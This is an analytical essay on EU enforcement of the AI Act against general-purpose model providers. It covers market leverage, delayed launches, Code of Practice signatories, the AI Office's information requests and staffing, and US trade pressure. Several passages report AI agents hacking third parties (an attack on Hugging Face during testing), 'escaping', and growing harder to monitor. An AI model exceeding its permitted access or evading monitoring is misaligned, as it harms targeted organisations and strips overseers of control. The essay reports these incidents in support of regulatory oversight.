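Bradford lists five conditions: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, the political will to make strict ones, customers who can't move elsewhere, and a product that companies can't cheaply split into regional versions. AI models meet the last condition only in part. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so a safety test it runs for the EU also protects customers in Texas. But the developer can easily vary features, filters and release dates by country. The EU therefore has a better chance of changing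 how developers test their models than of changing what they sell elsewhere.

Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion a year and makes a yearly profit of €3 billion in the EU. The largest fine under the AI Act would be €1.5 billion. The provider would comply if doing so cost €100 million a year, but it would do better to leave if the Commission demanded a safeguard that cost €4 billion a year.

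Another provider with the same turnover but only €500 million in EU sales would face a maximum fine of three times those sales. It might leave the EU over a much smaller demand, because it has so little to lose. The EU's power is therefore greatest over companies that sell a lot in Europe, such as the American leaders, and weakest over those that give their models away or earn their money in home markets outside the EU.

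### How providers can avoid it

A company with no business in the EU can ignore its rules. Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, built its database partly from photographs of Europeans. Data-protection authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

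In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights of its models.

Large American companies have more often delayed a product than stayed away. The table shows three well-known cases.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason given |
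|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish data-protection authority wanted more information about privacy |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Regulators objected to Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Apple said that EU competition rules could force it to weaken privacy and security |

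Europeans waited between four and 18 months for these products, and Meta AI arrived as a text assistant without the image tools that Americans had. Both sides can cite these cases, because providers withheld products from Europe but later released them, and Google gave users more control over their data before it released Bard there.

The cases provide little evidence about the AI Act. All three delays ended before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began, and the companies blamed privacy or competition law. No developer seems to have publicly cited Article 53 or 55 as its reason for holding back a model. Meta's exclusion of Europeans from Llama 4 comes closest, but Meta complained of unpredictable regulation in general.

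Restricting market access also does little about harm that happens before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and keeping a model off the European market afterwards could not have undone the damage. The EU still has some influence, because a company that wants to keep selling in Europe has a reason to answer its questions about tests run elsewhere.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

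Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the Code's copyright rules an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Because Meta didn't sign, it has made fewer specific promises that the Commission can hold it to. This could soon matter, because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies whose models were involved in recent hacking incidents, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

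The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. This fits the theory that the EU has most power over companies with large European sales. However, the Code was also easy for the leading American companies to accept, since several of them already had their own safety frameworks when experts drafted it. Their signatures do not show that they would accept a much more burdensome rule.

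### The first requests for information

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak had already reported the requests on 26 August.

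One set of questions covered how developers of the most advanced models protect them, use outside experts to test them, and monitor them after release. The other requested missing summaries of training data and details of how companies comply with copyright law.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name them at first, but Virkkunen later told the German press agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to *KI-Angriffe*. She suggested that some of the industry's talk of human extinction might be marketing, but said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

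According to Mondaq, the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, none of which had published a detailed summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If so, most of the first requests were about missing paperwork, and only a few were about dangerous agents.

The summaries are a good test of the EU's power because they take little effort to write and are easy to check. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 of them and thought that another 20 models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By that count, about a third were missing a year after the duty began. But many providers had published theirs as the enforcement date approached, which suggests that the prospect of fines changed their behaviour.

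### What the companies told the Commission

In early November Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing their answers. She did not say whether the replies were satisfactory. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents of the past few months, according to ECO. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached the two companies in October.

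The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected the EU. Uuk notes that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since then, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. But the Commission knew about the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July before the public did, because both companies had told it, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

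She explained the gaps by saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which is more worrying than a failure to send reports. Fining companies for hiding incidents can't produce reports of incidents that nobody noticed. The Commission would have to make companies monitor their agents better, which requires officials who know what good monitoring looks like.

OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission's request for information by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January at the latest. Officials might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it had asked for information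 and was assessing the replies.

By early December, the European Commission had announced no formal investigation under these rules and imposed no fine. Four months is too short to call this a failure. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission sent its first request to the social network X in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and issued a €120 million fine two years later. At that pace, a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028. If the leading models keep gaining 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they will by then score about 30 points higher than the models the Commission is asking about.

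### What the AI Office has to work with

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams. Soares reports that 34 of them work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave nearly the same figures earlier, so the Office had hardly grown before its new powers began.

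Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If all the new staff joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people in total, some of whom would be working on other parts of the AI Act.

Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames the Office's slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match the salaries that AI companies offer. The Office has also sought outside contractors to help it assess the risks of models. The contracts were worth €9.08 million in total, as Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported, about a tenth of what Meta has offered a single researcher.

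The EU's AI Office can get scientific advice more cheaply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and national authorities, and the Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This could be one of the best sources for a regulator far from the laboratories, because an engineer in San Francisco may know about an incident that the company has not reported.

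The Office's own ability to test models is less developed. In September the Commission said it was building secure environments for testing and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). ENISA can already test most of the leading models, but it looks mainly at hacking, and checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would need different testers.

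Until the Office can test models well, it has to rely heavily on what providers tell it. An open letter from three campaign groups, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. It asks the EU to develop ways of checking these declarations, such as verifying how much compute a company used or repeating its evaluations.

Axel Voss, a German member of von der Leyen's political group in the Parliament, was also critical, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The same newsletter summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still acquiring the technical knowledge it needs.

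How serious the shortage is depends on what the Office tries to do. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A team of 38 could follow perhaps five companies closely, with about seven people for each. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against devoting all resources to cyberattacks and loss of control because they make headlines. Her concern is fair, but the same team spread over more than 30 companies would have about one person for each. The compliance team could check training-data summaries, which takes much less expertise.

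### Whether European developers would help

If Europe had more frontier developers, the AI Office could hire from them. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, came from Google DeepMind, which is based in London. His appointment offers some support for Cyron and Jitsev's view that assessors need experience of building models. But European developers would also compete with the Office for engineers, and could pay them more.

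A region's own AI developers would also lobby against its rules, as Mistral already has. During negotiations over the AI Act in autumn 2023, the company argued that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the models themselves. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties.

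They did not get their way, since Articles 53 and 55 are binding. But the final law exempted open-source models from some duties, which suited Mistral, then best known for publishing its models' weights. Two months after the negotiations ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt that Mistral had used European independence as an argument when it was about to partner with a large American company.

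Mistral tried again in July 2025, when Mensch and more than 40 other European business leaders asked for a two-year pause of the AI Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose models. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, reported that a Commission official told lawmakers in September that no general moratorium was coming. Mistral had signed the Code by then, and the duties on models stayed in place.

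Mistral therefore partly succeeded. American companies lobbied too, but none of them could count on the French government to argue its case. A larger European industry would probably have more governments on its side. Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the EU's turn towards deregulation could erode its credibility in setting rules. Every successful request for delay also gives providers another reason to wait before they comply.

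Places with more developers have chosen milder penalties. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill that several AI companies had opposed. The law the state passed a year later caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what the EU could fine a large developer. South Korea funds its own developers, and its AI law caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The comparison suggests that Europe could write stricter rules partly because it had so little industry to protect, though these other governments may have wanted light rules regardless of their developers.

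More European developers would probably improve the Office's knowledge but weaken political support for enforcement. The EU can also get some of that knowledge by paying testers more or hiring people from abroad. Lobbying by those developers would be harder to avoid, especially if the EU had put public money into the companies it was supposed to regulate.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government objects to European digital rules in general, including the AI Act. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, as Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules* noted. That August, Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

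The pressure increased after the Commission fined X in December 2025. The US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral as an example. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the platform law, from the United States. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under its competition rules for large platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

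The Commission issued the Google fine despite the earlier threats, so American pressure has not stopped it from enforcing its laws. It is harder to know whether the pressure has slowed it. The New York Times found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting alone. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

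Europe's dependence on American models makes such threats more serious. According to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned in August that total dependence exposes Europe to a "kill switch" that others could use to punish or coerce it. The same article reports that between 70 and 80% of Europeans use American AI models. The Commission would therefore hurt many Europeans if it took those models off the market, and doing so would take months of procedure, whereas the US government cut off Fable 5 in one evening.

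The Commission is in a stronger position against one company at a time. If it threatened to restrict an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have good reason to take the threat seriously, because most customers could switch to Anthropic or Google. A threat against all the American developers at once would be much weaker, because Europeans would be left mostly with Mistral and Chinese open-weight models. Better alternatives, whether European or not, would make that threat more credible.

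The Commission can also make it harder for Washington to call enforcement an attack on American companies. Its first requests went to Chinese and European companies too, and Virkkunen pointed out in November that several American states were investigating the same kinds of incident. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, its case will look fairer if it asks Mistral the same questions about testing and monitoring agents.
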